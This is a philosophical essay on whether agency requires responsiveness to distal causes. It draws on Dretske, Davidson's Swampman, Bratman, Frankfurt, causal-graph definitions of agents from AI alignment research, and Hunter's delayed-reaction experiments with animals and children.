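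Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that Dretske failed to show how reasons cause behaviour. One objection is that a belief has no fixed effect. A man who believes that someone has insulted him may do nothing, return the insult, hit the other person or plot his downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. Dretske explains why C came to cause one kind of movement, but not why the same belief later causes another. Ludwig's deeper objection is that, on Dretske's account, C represents the light only after training has connected C to the press, so the fact that C represents the light cannot explain the connection. The connection is explained instead by the fact that C indicated the light during training.

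Neither objection weakens the proposal about agency much, because it requires only that past experience affect what an agent does, and the effect can vary with the agent's other beliefs. C's earlier correlation with the light is also the kind of remote cause the proposal needs. Lockery and Stich similarly endorse Dretske's account only in part, finding that it fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning in animals but misses necessary features of human thought.

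### Whose past counts?

If the history of an animal's ancestors counts as a distal cause, even a blink responds to distal causes, and the criterion is trivial for living things. The garage door would qualify too, because its owner's reasons for wiring it up would also be distal causes.

A defender might deny that evolution explains what individuals do. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared natural selection to a school that admits only children who can already read. The admission test explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can, which depends on that child's lessons. On this view, selection explains why nearly everyone alive blinks at a puff of air, but not why one particular woman does. Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative, because the survivors of each generation supply the genes for the next. The genes for a complex organ such as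 the eye would hardly ever have combined without earlier selection, so selection does help explain why an individual has one.

If Neander is right, the defender needs a limit that doesn't depend on this dispute. The simplest is to hold the individual's starting state fixed and ask whether its later experiences make a difference. If identical twins grow up on different continents and still blink at the same puff of air, their experiences make no difference to the blink. Dretske set a similar limit. He thought that an animal's reasons do not explain its instincts, because the internal state would trigger the movement regardless of what that state had indicated during the animal's life.

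This limit excludes the blink but not the limp of the man who broke his leg as a child. To exclude the limp as well, the defender has to say what is special about learning.

### Learning as a source of control

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent must control its actions, and that it does so only if it owns the mechanism that produces them. It comes to own this mechanism by learning, through its interactions with the world, which behaviour succeeds. Räz accepts that newborns are therefore not agents.

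He examines the idea with a simple learning program called Projective Simulation. In one game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. Each pairing of an arrow s with a move a has a weight h(s, a), which starts at 1, and the program chooses a move with probability

p(a | s) = h(s, a) / [h(s, left) + h(s, right)]

At first, both moves are equally likely regardless of the arrow. A successful block then adds 1 to the weight of the pairing of arrow and move that produced it. If the program never forgets, one success with the right arrow raises the probability of repeating that move from 1/2 to 2/3, and eight successes raise it to 9/10.

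Räz does not count the program's first moves as actions, because the designers set the probabilities and chance determined which moves it made. After training, the program's record of success, rather than its designers or chance, explains why it moves right when shown the right arrow. Räz is willing to call these later moves very rudimentary actions.

Räz argues that a system's behaviour can depend on its past without the system being an agent. In a harder version of the game, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. One trained program falls from over 90 per cent success to under 10 per cent and then recovers, whereas a program with fixed responses falls from perfect success to none. Räz then describes a rival that copes at least as well as the trained program. It repeats a move that earned a reward and switches after one that did not. Its moves therefore depend on the past, but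 Räz denies it even rudimentary agency because its designers decided in advance what it would do after every possible history. He concludes that agency requires the environment to be able to change the mechanism itself.

This distinction is hard to maintain. The learning program also has a fixed rule that covers every possible history. Its designers chose the network, the starting weights and the effect of a reward, which together determine the probability of each move after any sequence of rounds. Räz acknowledges that the network and the learning rule are not up to the program, and he discusses a richer version that can add connections. But the designers also have to supply the rule for adding them.

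He also argues on practical grounds that, in a grid with a hidden target, a program that doesn't learn would have to store a route to every position the target might occupy, and the number of possible grids grows exponentially once walls can appear anywhere. A learning program cuts its journey to the target from several hundred moves to about 15. This is a good reason to expect that anything able to cope with a complicated world will have learned how. It makes learning a common sign of agency, but not a necessary condition. A newly hatched turtle crawling towards the sea has learned nothing about beaches, but many people would still call it an agent.

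Potter and Mitchell defend the importance of history in a different way. A pattern of activity in one group of neurons has an effect only because other neurons respond to it. Potter and Mitchell argue that those neurons respond as they do because the pattern has a meaning. It accompanied food or danger in the past, and responding to it helped the animal or its ancestors survive. They conclude that nobody can understand an organism's behaviour from its physical state at a single instant.

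Including ancestors brings back the problem of the blink. The argument also has a deeper weakness, because the neurons would respond in the same way however they had come to be connected. The past explains the brain's wiring, but the wiring produces the response, and the complete present state screens off everything earlier. If the meaning of a pattern consists in its history, it is unclear what the meaning adds to the effect of the wiring.

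### A copy without a past

Donald Davidson described an extreme case of this in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). He imagined standing in a swamp near a dead tree when lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. It behaves just as he would have, but it did not exist before the lightning strike.

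The Swampman looks like a counterexample to any view that makes past experience necessary for agency. No friend or brain scanner could tell the copy from Davidson, so if Davidson was an agent, it is natural to say that the copy is one too. Ludwig makes the same point against Dretske with a person who has existed for only five minutes. A man who became convinced that he was such a person would still say that he opened the window because he wanted some air, and his explanation seems perfectly good.

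Davidson drew the opposite conclusion. He held that the Swampman cannot recognise his friends, since it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes. A defender of the distal criterion can agree and say that the Swampman only moves as an agent would. But then being an agent makes no difference to what a system does, now or later. The criterion also makes agency begin at an odd point. If a passer-by tells the Swampman that the road is flooded, it will take another route ten minutes later because of what it heard. By the criterion it has then become an agent, although nothing about how it works has changed.

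Another reply is to require only the capacity to respond to past experience. The Swampman has this capacity from the first instant, since it would remember a warning if it heard one. So does a patient who wakes up with no memories but can form new ones. However, accepting this reply means giving up the claim that an agent's actions actually depend on remote causes. Something is then an agent because of its present internal organisation, and dependence on the past is how that organisation becomes apparent over time.

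The defender could instead count the lightning as part of the Swampman's past, since a slightly different strike would have produced a creature with different habits. But the Swampman learned nothing from the lightning. If that kind of cause is enough, then the accident that caused the limp is enough too, and the restriction to experience no longer holds.

A definition of agency has to cover unlikely cases, so the story matters however improbable it is. Someone who regards causal disconnectedness only as a common sign of agency could reasonably dismiss it. Some duplicates, though, are easy to make. If someone copied the weights of Räz's trained program onto a second machine, that machine would block nine attackers in ten without ever having encountered one. One could say that the second machine continues the first one's history, but then a system can inherit experience, and it becomes harder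 to explain why an animal cannot inherit its ancestors' experience.

The appeal to capacity has the fewest drawbacks, since it keeps the intuitive verdict on the Swampman and still excludes the blink and the limp. It does so by making the criterion depend more on the internal state that makes an agent responsive to remote causes than on the causes themselves.

### How a plan settles later choices

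The Swampman would also carry out Davidson's plans. If Davidson had meant to finish a paper that evening, the copy would finish it, although it never decided to. It could do this because a plan affects action through whatever represents it now, not through the future event. In the same way, the woman's taking her umbrella did not depend on whether her evening walk ever took place.

A plan can be remote because it was made long ago or because it concerns the distant future, and the two are easy to confuse. If someone stops at a shop because she promised last year to buy a birthday card today, her promise is a distal cause of what she does now. If she decides this second to retire in thirty years, her plan concerns the distant future, but it is too recent to be a distal cause of what she does now.

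Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the standard account of what an intention does between the decision and the action. Suppose a teacher decides on Monday to take the 9.10 train to Leeds on Thursday to visit her sister. She stops deliberating about whether to go and starts working out how to get to the station and who will feed the cat. When her dentist offers her a Thursday appointment at ten, she turns it down because it doesn't fit her plan, without weighing the check-up against the visit. On Thursday it is raining and she would rather stay in bed, but she gets up without reconsidering. She would reconsider if the line closed or her sister fell ill.

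Unlike an intention, a desire does not settle what a person will do. The teacher may want both to visit her sister and to spend a day at home. Bratman argues that people need intentions because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their future selves. A habit of not reconsidering can be sensible for them even if it occasionally leads to a worse result than fresh thought would have, though it becomes stubbornness if taken too far.

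Her case fits the proposal better than the trained rat's does. A colleague with the same wishes and the same view of the rain, who differed only in having made no decision on Monday, might well stay at home on Thursday.

An intention can make this difference without guaranteeing the action. In *How Do We Ever Get Up?*, Keil points out that philosophers have proposed desires, volitions and intentions as the immediate cause of action, and that each can occur without action following. He argues that the onset of a belief or desire can still cause an action, on an account of causation based on what would have happened without it. The teacher might have stayed in bed despite her decision, but if she got up and would not have done so without it, the decision was a cause.

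Dretske's distinction also applies to plans. *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions* uses it to argue that physical and mental explanations of an action may complement each other. For example, a man decides at breakfast to post a letter when he passes the postbox. Hours later, seeing the postbox triggers his hand to move, and the decision explains why the postbox has that effect on him today. He acquired this link through a single decision, without the many rewarded trials the rat needed.

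### Plans or a series of immediate choices?

Some researchers think that extended agency needs no special state of intending. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes to Sripada (2025) the view that extended agency reduces to a series of proximal decisions, each only about what to do at the next choice point. On this view, someone who spends half a day assembling a cupboard carries on because continuing looks like the best option at each step, not because a plan controls the afternoon. The project stays coherent because the rewards stay much the same. Memory supplies a map of the options and what they are worth.

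The paper argues against this view with the example of a demanding task that someone must finish before Friday. They can put it off each day, but each delay adds a risk that something will prevent them from ever doing it. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that Friday is the last possible day, the finished task is worth 20, the effort takes away 6, and each day's delay carries a 5 per cent risk. On Sunday, doing the task on Monday looks worth 20 − 6 = 14, and leaving it until Tuesday looks worth 0.95 × 14 = 13.3, so Monday is better.

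Now suppose that effort feels twice as burdensome when the time comes to act. On Monday, starting at once is worth only 20 − 12 = 8, while waiting until Tuesday still looks worth 13.3. The comparison comes out the same way every morning, so a person who decides afresh each day waits until Friday, when there is about a 19 per cent chance that something has got in the way. Foresight does not help, because on Monday even waiting until Friday looks worth about 11.4, which is more than 8. An intention formed on Sunday helps if the person acts on it on Monday without comparing the options again.

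According to the paper, psychological studies have shown that people can plan such a task and do it early in the week. The paper considers three ways that models based on reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, might explain this. Acting early may show that the task was not costly after all for the people who did it. People may instead calculate the growing risk and adopt a higher-level policy that overrides the daily comparison, or they may simulate the early action and link its steps into a single sequence. The paper finds all three explanations unsatisfactory and attributes their failure to the models' use of memory, which stores facts and past episodes but not a commitment to a future action.

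A supporter of the proximal view could also treat the earlier decision as one more fact that the person remembers. If self-reproach for going back on it would lower the value of waiting by 6, then on Monday waiting is worth 13.3 − 6 = 7.3, less than the 8 for starting at once. The model now predicts early action using only immediate choices. But the supporter has to explain why merely having decided should lower the value of waiting, and the obvious explanation is that deciding creates a commitment.

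The dispute has only limited importance for the distal criterion. Even on the strictest proximal view, a person's understanding of the options comes from past experience, so the immediate situation alone does not determine the choice. The view does threaten the idea that plans give people some independence from the present beyond what learning provides. One could test that idea by comparing people who have the same knowledge and preferences but differ in whether they made a decision beforehand. If they acted differently, the decision would have had its own effect, whether through a commitment or through a remembered fact that made changing course less attractive.

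### Guidance while the movement happens

Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) argues that the difference between an action and a mere bodily movement must lie in the person's relation to the movement while it is happening, not in its causes. If the causes made the difference, the two could be exactly alike while they were happening, and a person could know that he was acting only by knowing how his movement had come about.

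He described a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as a signal for his accomplices to start a robbery. The thought makes him so anxious that his hand shakes and the drink spills. The spill depends on an earlier agreement and on a plan for the next few minutes, so it has both kinds of distal cause that the proposal mentions. Yet the spill just happens to him and is not his action.

According to Frankfurt, the missing element is guidance. An agent guides a movement when it would adjust the movement if something went wrong, even if it never actually intervenes. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and leave the controls alone, but the car is still under the driver's guidance because he is ready and able to correct it. Frankfurt also distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent. A person's pupils widen and narrow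 purposefully as the light changes, but the person isn't adjusting them.

Guidance easily handles cases that are difficult for the distal criterion. The man with the limp is not steering his gait towards limping, and a delay line does not correct its output if someone disturbs it. Guidance also seems to fit our judgements about degrees of control better. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, compares a person who steals a loaf because it is the only way to feed their family with one who steals for fun, and says that we see less control in the desperate theft. The desperate thief may have planned for longer and drawn on more experience, but lacks an acceptable alternative at the time.

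A defender could reply that Frankfurt asked which movements are actions, whereas the criterion is about which systems are agents. The robber is an agent whether or not he meant to spill the drink. This is true, but the criterion still can't be used to tell when an agent is acting, which most people would expect a theory of agency to explain.

A stronger reply is that guidance itself depends on distal causes. To correct a movement, an agent needs a standard for what it should be, and the surroundings often do not supply one. If someone bumps the elbows of two people who are writing, each corrects the pen towards the word they had in mind. Even if the paper, the pen and the bump are identical, the corrections differ because the writers learned different languages or decided to write different things. Past experience and plans therefore help guide the movement as it happens, by setting the standard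 for correcting it. The robber's plan, by contrast, caused his hand to shake but did not guide the shaking.

The reply also helps explain what makes guidance the agent's own, a question Frankfurt left largely open. What a person has learned and decided can change what she does with her hand in many ways, but it has little direct influence on her pupils. Perhaps guidance belongs to the whole agent when her own experience and plans can reset its standard. On this account, guidance and responsiveness to distal causes are different parts of agency.

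However, Frankfurt did not restrict guidance to creatures that plan. He thought that a spider walking along the ground guides its legs, but would not be guiding them if a boy had tied strings to them and was pulling. A newly hatched spider can also walk, and it corrects its steps on rough ground without having learned to or decided where to go. A defender of the criterion has to say either that the hatchling is not yet acting, or that an animal can guide its movements before it has any past to draw on.

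## Causal models: how remote consequences shape what an agent does

The teacher's plan to visit her sister came before everything she did on Thursday morning, but the visit itself would come afterwards. The distal criterion concerns only what comes before an action. Several artificial intelligence researchers have instead used causal graphs to try to define an agent by what comes after its actions.

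A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to any other it directly affects. In the umbrella example, arrows run from the forecast to the woman's plan, from the plan to the umbrella, and from the umbrella to whether she is dry in the evening. Each variable also has a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, based on the values of the variables that point to it. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Interventions are usually written with "do", so do(A) means setting the action A from outside. If someone puts an umbrella in the woman's hand, she is more likely to be dry in the evening, but the forecast does not change.

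### Steering something far away

*Optimization at a Distance* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, models an agent and its environment as a graph, with a cut separating the two. Arrows that cross the cut into the agent are observations, and arrows that cross out of it are actions. The agent optimizes some variables, meaning that its actions steer them towards particular values.

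This picture has three problems. First, molecules in a person's hair constantly collide with air molecules, so countless arrows that nobody would call actions or observations cross the cut. Second, it is unclear where the cut should go, since a driver often thinks of the car as part of himself. Third, we could draw the cut around a rock, call everything it does to its surroundings an action, and claim that it optimizes for taking exactly those actions. The same argument would make anything an agent, which makes the standard useless.

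Wentworth's solution is to require that the target be far from the agent. Two parts of a graph are far apart when many layers of variables lie between them. If someone is planning a party, the layers might be snapshots of the world at each moment between sending the invitations and the party.

Most information is lost along such a chain. Suppose ten of the faulty repeaters from the coin example, each wrong one time in ten, are placed in a row so that each repeats the output of the one before. The first output carries 0.53 bits of information about the original toss, but the tenth carries less than 0.01. If ten people pass along a sealed box with five coins in it, the last person receives exactly five coins. The result Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem generalises this contrast. It states that distant parts of a graph affect each other only through information that passes almost without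 loss through the layers between them. He calls this information an abstract summary, and it is usually small.

He then redefines actions and observations as the contents of these summaries. This excludes the collisions between hair and air, apart from a few overall quantities such as temperature and pressure. The date on a party invitation is part of the host's action, but the exact pressure of the pen is not. The position of the cut also matters less, because the same summary reaches the party whether we draw the cut at the host's fingertips or at the letterbox.

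This helps less with the distal criterion's boundary problem. Whether the shopper's list counts as part of him matters for the distal criterion, but not for an account based on what his shopping achieves, because he buys the same food either way.

### Distal effects and distal causes

Wentworth's requirement concerns the effects an action has much later, whereas the distal criterion concerns the causes it had much earlier. A system can have either without the other. An echo depends on a shout two seconds ago but steers nothing. A chess program that searches afresh at every turn steers the game towards a checkmate twenty moves away without drawing on its past.

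Something can also have remote effects without steering toward them. A volcanic eruption can ruin harvests on another continent a year later, but it would have happened in the same way even if ash improved harvests.

A plan involves both kinds of distance. The woman formed her plan in the morning, so it is a distal cause of her taking the umbrella. The plan is about staying dry in the evening, which is a distal effect of taking it.

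### Turning a distant goal into a present preference

When Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, first suggested to Wentworth that optimizing distant things might be important, Wentworth raised an objection. Suppose that an agent wants some distant variable X to turn out well, and that u(X) measures how good each outcome is. We can then define a value for each present action:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

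The right-hand side is the probability-weighted average value of the outcome if someone sets the action to A. We can compute it by dynamic programming, which values the states in the last layer, then gives each state in the layer before the average value of what follows, and continues back to the action.

Suppose a dry evening is worth 10 to the woman and a wet one is worth 0. She has a 90 per cent chance of staying dry with an umbrella and an 80 per cent chance with a raincoat, so the umbrella is worth 9 and the raincoat 8. Someone who did not care about the evening, but valued carrying an umbrella at 9 and a raincoat at 8, would make the same choice. If every distant goal is equivalent to a preference about present actions, then requiring an agent's goals to be distant seems to exclude nothing.

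Wentworth replies that the translation works in only one direction. Every distant goal yields a preference over present actions, but not every such preference comes from a distant goal. For example, a man waiting for a bus can tap his left foot or his right, and nothing that happens next week depends on which. If X is anything about next week, u′ is the same for both feet, whatever u is. So a strong preference for tapping the left foot cannot come from a goal about next week. Preferences over present actions can describe both the rock and the woman, so they do not separate agents from other things, but distant goals might. Wentworth adds that he has only answered one objection and has not yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't.

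The equivalence also holds only as long as the world works in the same way. Suppose a gale is coming that will turn umbrellas inside out, cutting the chance of staying dry with one to 20 per cent. A woman who knows this and wants a dry evening now values the umbrella at 2 and the raincoat still at 8, so she switches to the raincoat. Someone who simply likes umbrellas, and rates them 9 to the raincoat's 8, still takes the umbrella. On a single calm day both would take the umbrella, so an observer could not tell them apart by their choice.

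### Rocks, bacteria and nearby goals

In the comments on the post, a reader called aysja asked about a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, so that the rock affects distant things. Drawing a boundary around the rock alone would make it the optimizer, which seems wrong, but a boundary around the person alone leaves out the rock, which determines the buttons they press. Wentworth answered that his post offers necessary conditions for being an optimizer and was not meant to settle which boundaries are natural. He added that it omits at least one necessary condition, that the optimization must be robust to changes in the environment. He thinks a rock looks unlike an optimizer because it lacks this robustness.

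The same reader doubted that agents always aim at distant things. Bacteria follow chemical gradients, which seems agent-like, yet the chemicals they are after are right next to them. Wentworth replied that most agent-like things that persist over time are optimizing their own future state, and that this future state is a long way from the present decision. (A bacterium also relies on its recent past here, since, as he explained in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, it tracks whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it swims.)

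The reply makes the requirement much easier to meet. Another commenter, ryan_b, recalled a story he could not trace about a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. Its point was that atoms would do extremely well if evolution rewarded passing on information instead of having descendants, because they hardly ever change. By that reasoning, the rock could be optimizing too, with the target of still being a rock next year. Distance alone does not exclude the rock, but robustness does. A bacterium that is moved changes its behaviour to reach food from its new place, while a rock thrown in a river does nothing to avoid wearing away.

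Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to it. He suggested that such an agent will nearly always have to control distant things as a means, because the nearby things depend on the rest of the world. Wentworth replied instead that he probably doesn't care about an agent that really cares about nothing far away, even as a means, because it will stay in its corner and rarely matter to him.

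That is a good reason for a researcher to study other agents first, but anyone who offers it gives up the claim that distance is necessary for agency. A man who scratches an itch wants relief on his own skin within a second, yet he acts as surely as a man who plans a party.

### Adapting when consequences change

When the gale changed the consequences of carrying an umbrella, the woman who wants a dry evening changed her choice, but the person who merely likes umbrellas did not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm qualifies because it would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because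 its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

They work through an example with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

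pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it heads left, its chance is 0.30, so it should head right.

The ordinary causal graph has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to the cheese. It shows what follows from the choice, but not why the mouse makes it. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones that point to it. The mechanism variable for the position sets the slipperiness p, the one for getting the cheese sets q, and the one for the choice is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can then change p or q and see whether the policy changes.

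| p | q | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

When the cheese is probably on the right and the floor is extremely slippery, the mouse does best to head left, so that it slides right. If its policy follows the last column, arrows run from both p and q to the policy.

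The mouse can adapt only if it knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting it play many times under the new conditions and recording what it does once its behaviour has settled. Changing the ice for a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, would show only how the mouse acts on the changed ice when it follows its old policy.

A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter changes the setup so that whether the mouse gets the cheese no longer depends on its position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops adapting even to the location of the cheese, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about. By contrast, loosening one domino in a falling row does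 not change how the others respond when something hits them, so the dominoes do not count as an agent under this method.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly, but only under strong assumptions. One is that an agent always switches to the best policy for its goal, whatever the experimenter changes, which no real mouse does. The procedure also merges a person and a helpful robot into one agent if they share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is an error.

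### Thermostats, frozen policies and reflexes

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt to the change. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the larger system is an agent.

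They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training adjusts a policy until it earns high rewards, and engineers may then freeze it so that it no longer changes in use. A simple policy frozen after learning to go right for cheese will keep going right after the cheese has moved, whereas training with the cheese in its new place would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

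The qualification "in general" is important. Räz's rival program repeats a move after a reward and switches after a failure. It never changes this rule, but it changes its moves soon after the arrows' meanings reverse. It therefore adapts its policy only if "policy" means the move it currently favours rather than the permanent rule. In *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt, without further training.

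Kenton and colleagues admit that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. A commenter on the *Discovering Agents* post objects that most people think of an agent as a physical thing, not as a thing plus the process that created it, and suggests that "consequentialist" would be a better word for what the definition describes.

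Ryan Carey raised the harder case of a spinal reflex in the discussion of zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the online summary of the paper. He asked whether the reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat reflects its designers' decisions.

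If adaptation by evolution counts, every living thing counts as an agent, and the problem of ancestral history returns. Everitt's remedy is also similar to the one available to the distal criterion. He distinguishes "proper agents", which are agents in themselves, from systems that inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A human is a proper agent because she can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt described his ideas on this as half-developed.

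The *Discovering Agents* commenter also argues that there is no clear line between ordinary variables and mechanisms. The paper's repeated trials suggest that mechanisms change only between rounds, but a person can change her policy after a single event. The woman with the umbrella may always have followed the rule "take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain", in which case the forecast is an ordinary observation and her policy has not changed. Or she may have learned from the forecast that going without an umbrella would have a different consequence today, and changed her policy. Both descriptions fit what she did, but if umbrellas stopped keeping out the rain, only a woman who adapts to consequences would leave hers at home.

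### The future affecting the past

In ordinary causal graphs, arrows run from earlier to later events, but in the mouse's graph the arrows between mechanisms run backwards, from the position and the cheese to the choice. Kenton and colleagues point out that this matches a definition by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Saving Time* (2021), he writes that "agency is time travel", meaning that an agent is a mechanism by which the future can affect the past. An agent works out what its actions would lead to and chooses between them on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action that precedes it.

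A consequence cannot literally cause an action that comes before it, and Garrabrant does not claim that it can. He distinguishes the consequence from a model of the consequence, which exists before the action and shapes it. For example, a woman carries an umbrella because of her model of a wet evening, even if the evening turns out dry.

The mouse's case doesn't involve backward causation either. The ice was already slippery before the mouse moved, and the mouse had learned this in earlier rounds. Previous pieces of cheese influence its behaviour, even though the influence seems to come from the next piece. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If he replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he would water it less. His habit depends on the greenness he has seen or can foresee, not on how green the lawn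 actually turns out to be next week.

Garrabrant thinks that causal graphs in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory, have trouble representing how remote consequences shape what an agent does. A model is a coarse version of the thing it models. For example, "It rains this evening" leaves out nearly everything about the evening's weather, and the full details determine whether it is true. A graph containing both would normally have an arrow from the details to the coarse version, but in agency the coarse version comes first. Garrabrant considers dropping the arrow and putting the coarse version upstream. He objects that one could then add a second copy of it downstream of the details, and nothing in the graph would prevent swapping the two copies.

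The two copies are easy to tell apart in the woman's case. One is a belief in her head, which the morning's forecast changed, and the other is a fact about the evening. They can also differ, since her belief may be false. Telling them apart is harder in the puzzles that interest Garrabrant, where a predictor has a perfect model of what someone will do and the two copies always match.

### Where the accounts disagree

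The distal criterion and the two accounts based on consequences classify even ordinary cases differently. The table applies all three to each system on its own, without its designers or ancestors. Wentworth offers his requirement as a necessary condition, so meeting it does not by itself make something an agent.

| System | Depends on its own remote past | Steers something far away | Adapts when consequences change |
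|---|---|---|---|
| Delay line | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably, the room's later temperature | No |
| Chess program that searches afresh, with built-in rules | No | Yes | No |
| Frozen policy trained for a later reward | Yes, through training | Yes | Generally no |
| Newly hatched turtle crawling to the sea | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Woman with the umbrella | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The frozen policy shows the disagreement most clearly. Like Dretske's trained rat, it passes the distal criterion because the consequences of its past behavior shaped what it does now. But the rat would eventually stop pressing the lever if this no longer brought food, whereas the frozen policy would keep behaving as it was trained to, even if the results changed. It therefore fails the criterion of Kenton and colleagues, which requires that new experience could still change what the system does.

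A system that adapts will usually also be causally disconnected. Suppose the chess program uses whatever rules its owner typed in that morning. It now adapts if she changes how the knight moves, and its move in a given position depends on what she typed hours ago. In general, if the present surroundings do not reveal that an action's consequences have changed, a system can adapt only by relying on something it learned earlier. The exception is a change that is visible when the system acts. A device that reads p and q off a sign beside the ice and looks up the better direction in a printed table would adapt perfectly while being purely reactive.

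Behaviour can depend on the past without being sensitive to its own consequences. An echo, a limp that the man cannot suppress and a delayed recording all depend on the past, but none of them would change if its consequences did. A defender of the proposal could therefore define "past experience" more exactly, as only those past events that inform a system about what its actions lead to. The fracture that caused the limp would then no longer count. If the defender instead asked only whether a system would adapt to changed consequences, the Swampman would also meet the criterion.

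Agency might also come in degrees on this view. MacDermott and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species may take thousands of years to grow thicker fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. Speed of adaptation is only one of their dimensions, and a system can rank high on one and low on another, so the dimensions don't yield a single scale of agency. For example, they rank AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, above humans in how coherently it pursues a goal but far below them in the range of things it can do.

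The narrower criterion would exclude some actions too. A man promises a dying friend that he will read a poem aloud every year on her birthday. He reads it alone, nobody will ever know, and he expects nothing to come of it. His reading depends on a distal cause, and most people would call it an action. But it aims at no later effect, so he has no reason to change it if its effects change. Wentworth could say that the man's goal is the reading itself, but then the man is optimizing his own actions, which the distance requirement was meant to rule out in the case of the rock.

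## Experiments on animals and brains: acting without a present stimulus

The man reads his dead friend's poem because of a promise he made years ago, not because anything in the room prompts him to. Experimenters can study a much simpler version of this in animals. They show an animal a cue, take the cue away, and make the animal wait before it can act. If the animal still acts on the cue, they then have to find out what preserved the cue's effect during the delay.

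### Hunter's three boxes

Walter Hunter (1913), in *The delayed reaction in animals and children*, studied how mammals behave when the stimulus that determines the right response is absent when they respond. He first trained his subjects to look for food in whichever of three boxes had a light on, which took some rats 160 trials and others as many as 480. Then he held the subject back, lit one box, turned the light off, and let the subject go after a delay. The table gives the longest delay each species managed.

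| Subjects | Number tested | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 22 | 10 seconds |
| Raccoons | 4 | 25 seconds |
| Dogs | 2 | 5 minutes |
| Children | 5 | 25 minutes |

All three boxes were dark when Hunter opened the door, so the subject could not tell which one to choose by looking at them. If each box was lit equally often, a subject that always chose correctly would score log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, on the stronger test from information theory. The behavior of Dretske's trained rat depends on the past only through its training, whereas the choices of Hunter's subjects also depended on a light they had seen a moment earlier.

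However, the rats and dogs got through the delay simply by turning towards the light when it came on and pointing that way until Hunter released them. A rat that lost this orientation even briefly might enter any of the boxes.

A rat that keeps its position could be following the rule "run straight ahead". The box in front of its nose is a present stimulus, and once we know which box that is, knowing about the earlier light doesn't help us predict where the rat will go. Under this rule, the rat would be a reactive system during its run. The trace of the light would be stored in the angle between the rat and the room, much as the repeater's toss could be stored on a slip of paper.

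The raccoons, by contrast, ran around the release box and clawed at it during the delay, and Hunter sometimes bent down and shouted at them. They still made correct choices, and 89 per cent of these began from the wrong orientation. The children also chose correctly after he had distracted them with stories and drawing.

Hunter suggested that the raccoons and children relied on an internal cue that an observer could not see, probably a muscular sensation. His rival Lawrence Cole thought raccoons had mental images. Watson, the behaviourist, proposed that the children gave themselves verbal instructions, such as to go to the box in front when the door opened. He admitted that no known mechanism explained the raccoons' behaviour, but he suspected that they could smell the right box, because Hunter had not fully controlled for smell or the warmth of the lamp. If so, the raccoons too were responding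 to a present stimulus.

A later study, *Comparative behavior of primates. III. Complicated delayed reaction tests on primates*, tested more directly whether the animals relied on posture. The experimenter disoriented and distracted them during the delay and found that they did not depend on gross body orientation. In other tests, an animal faced two delayed problems at once, or watched the containers being moved. It could not solve either kind of test just by keeping its body pointed at one spot.

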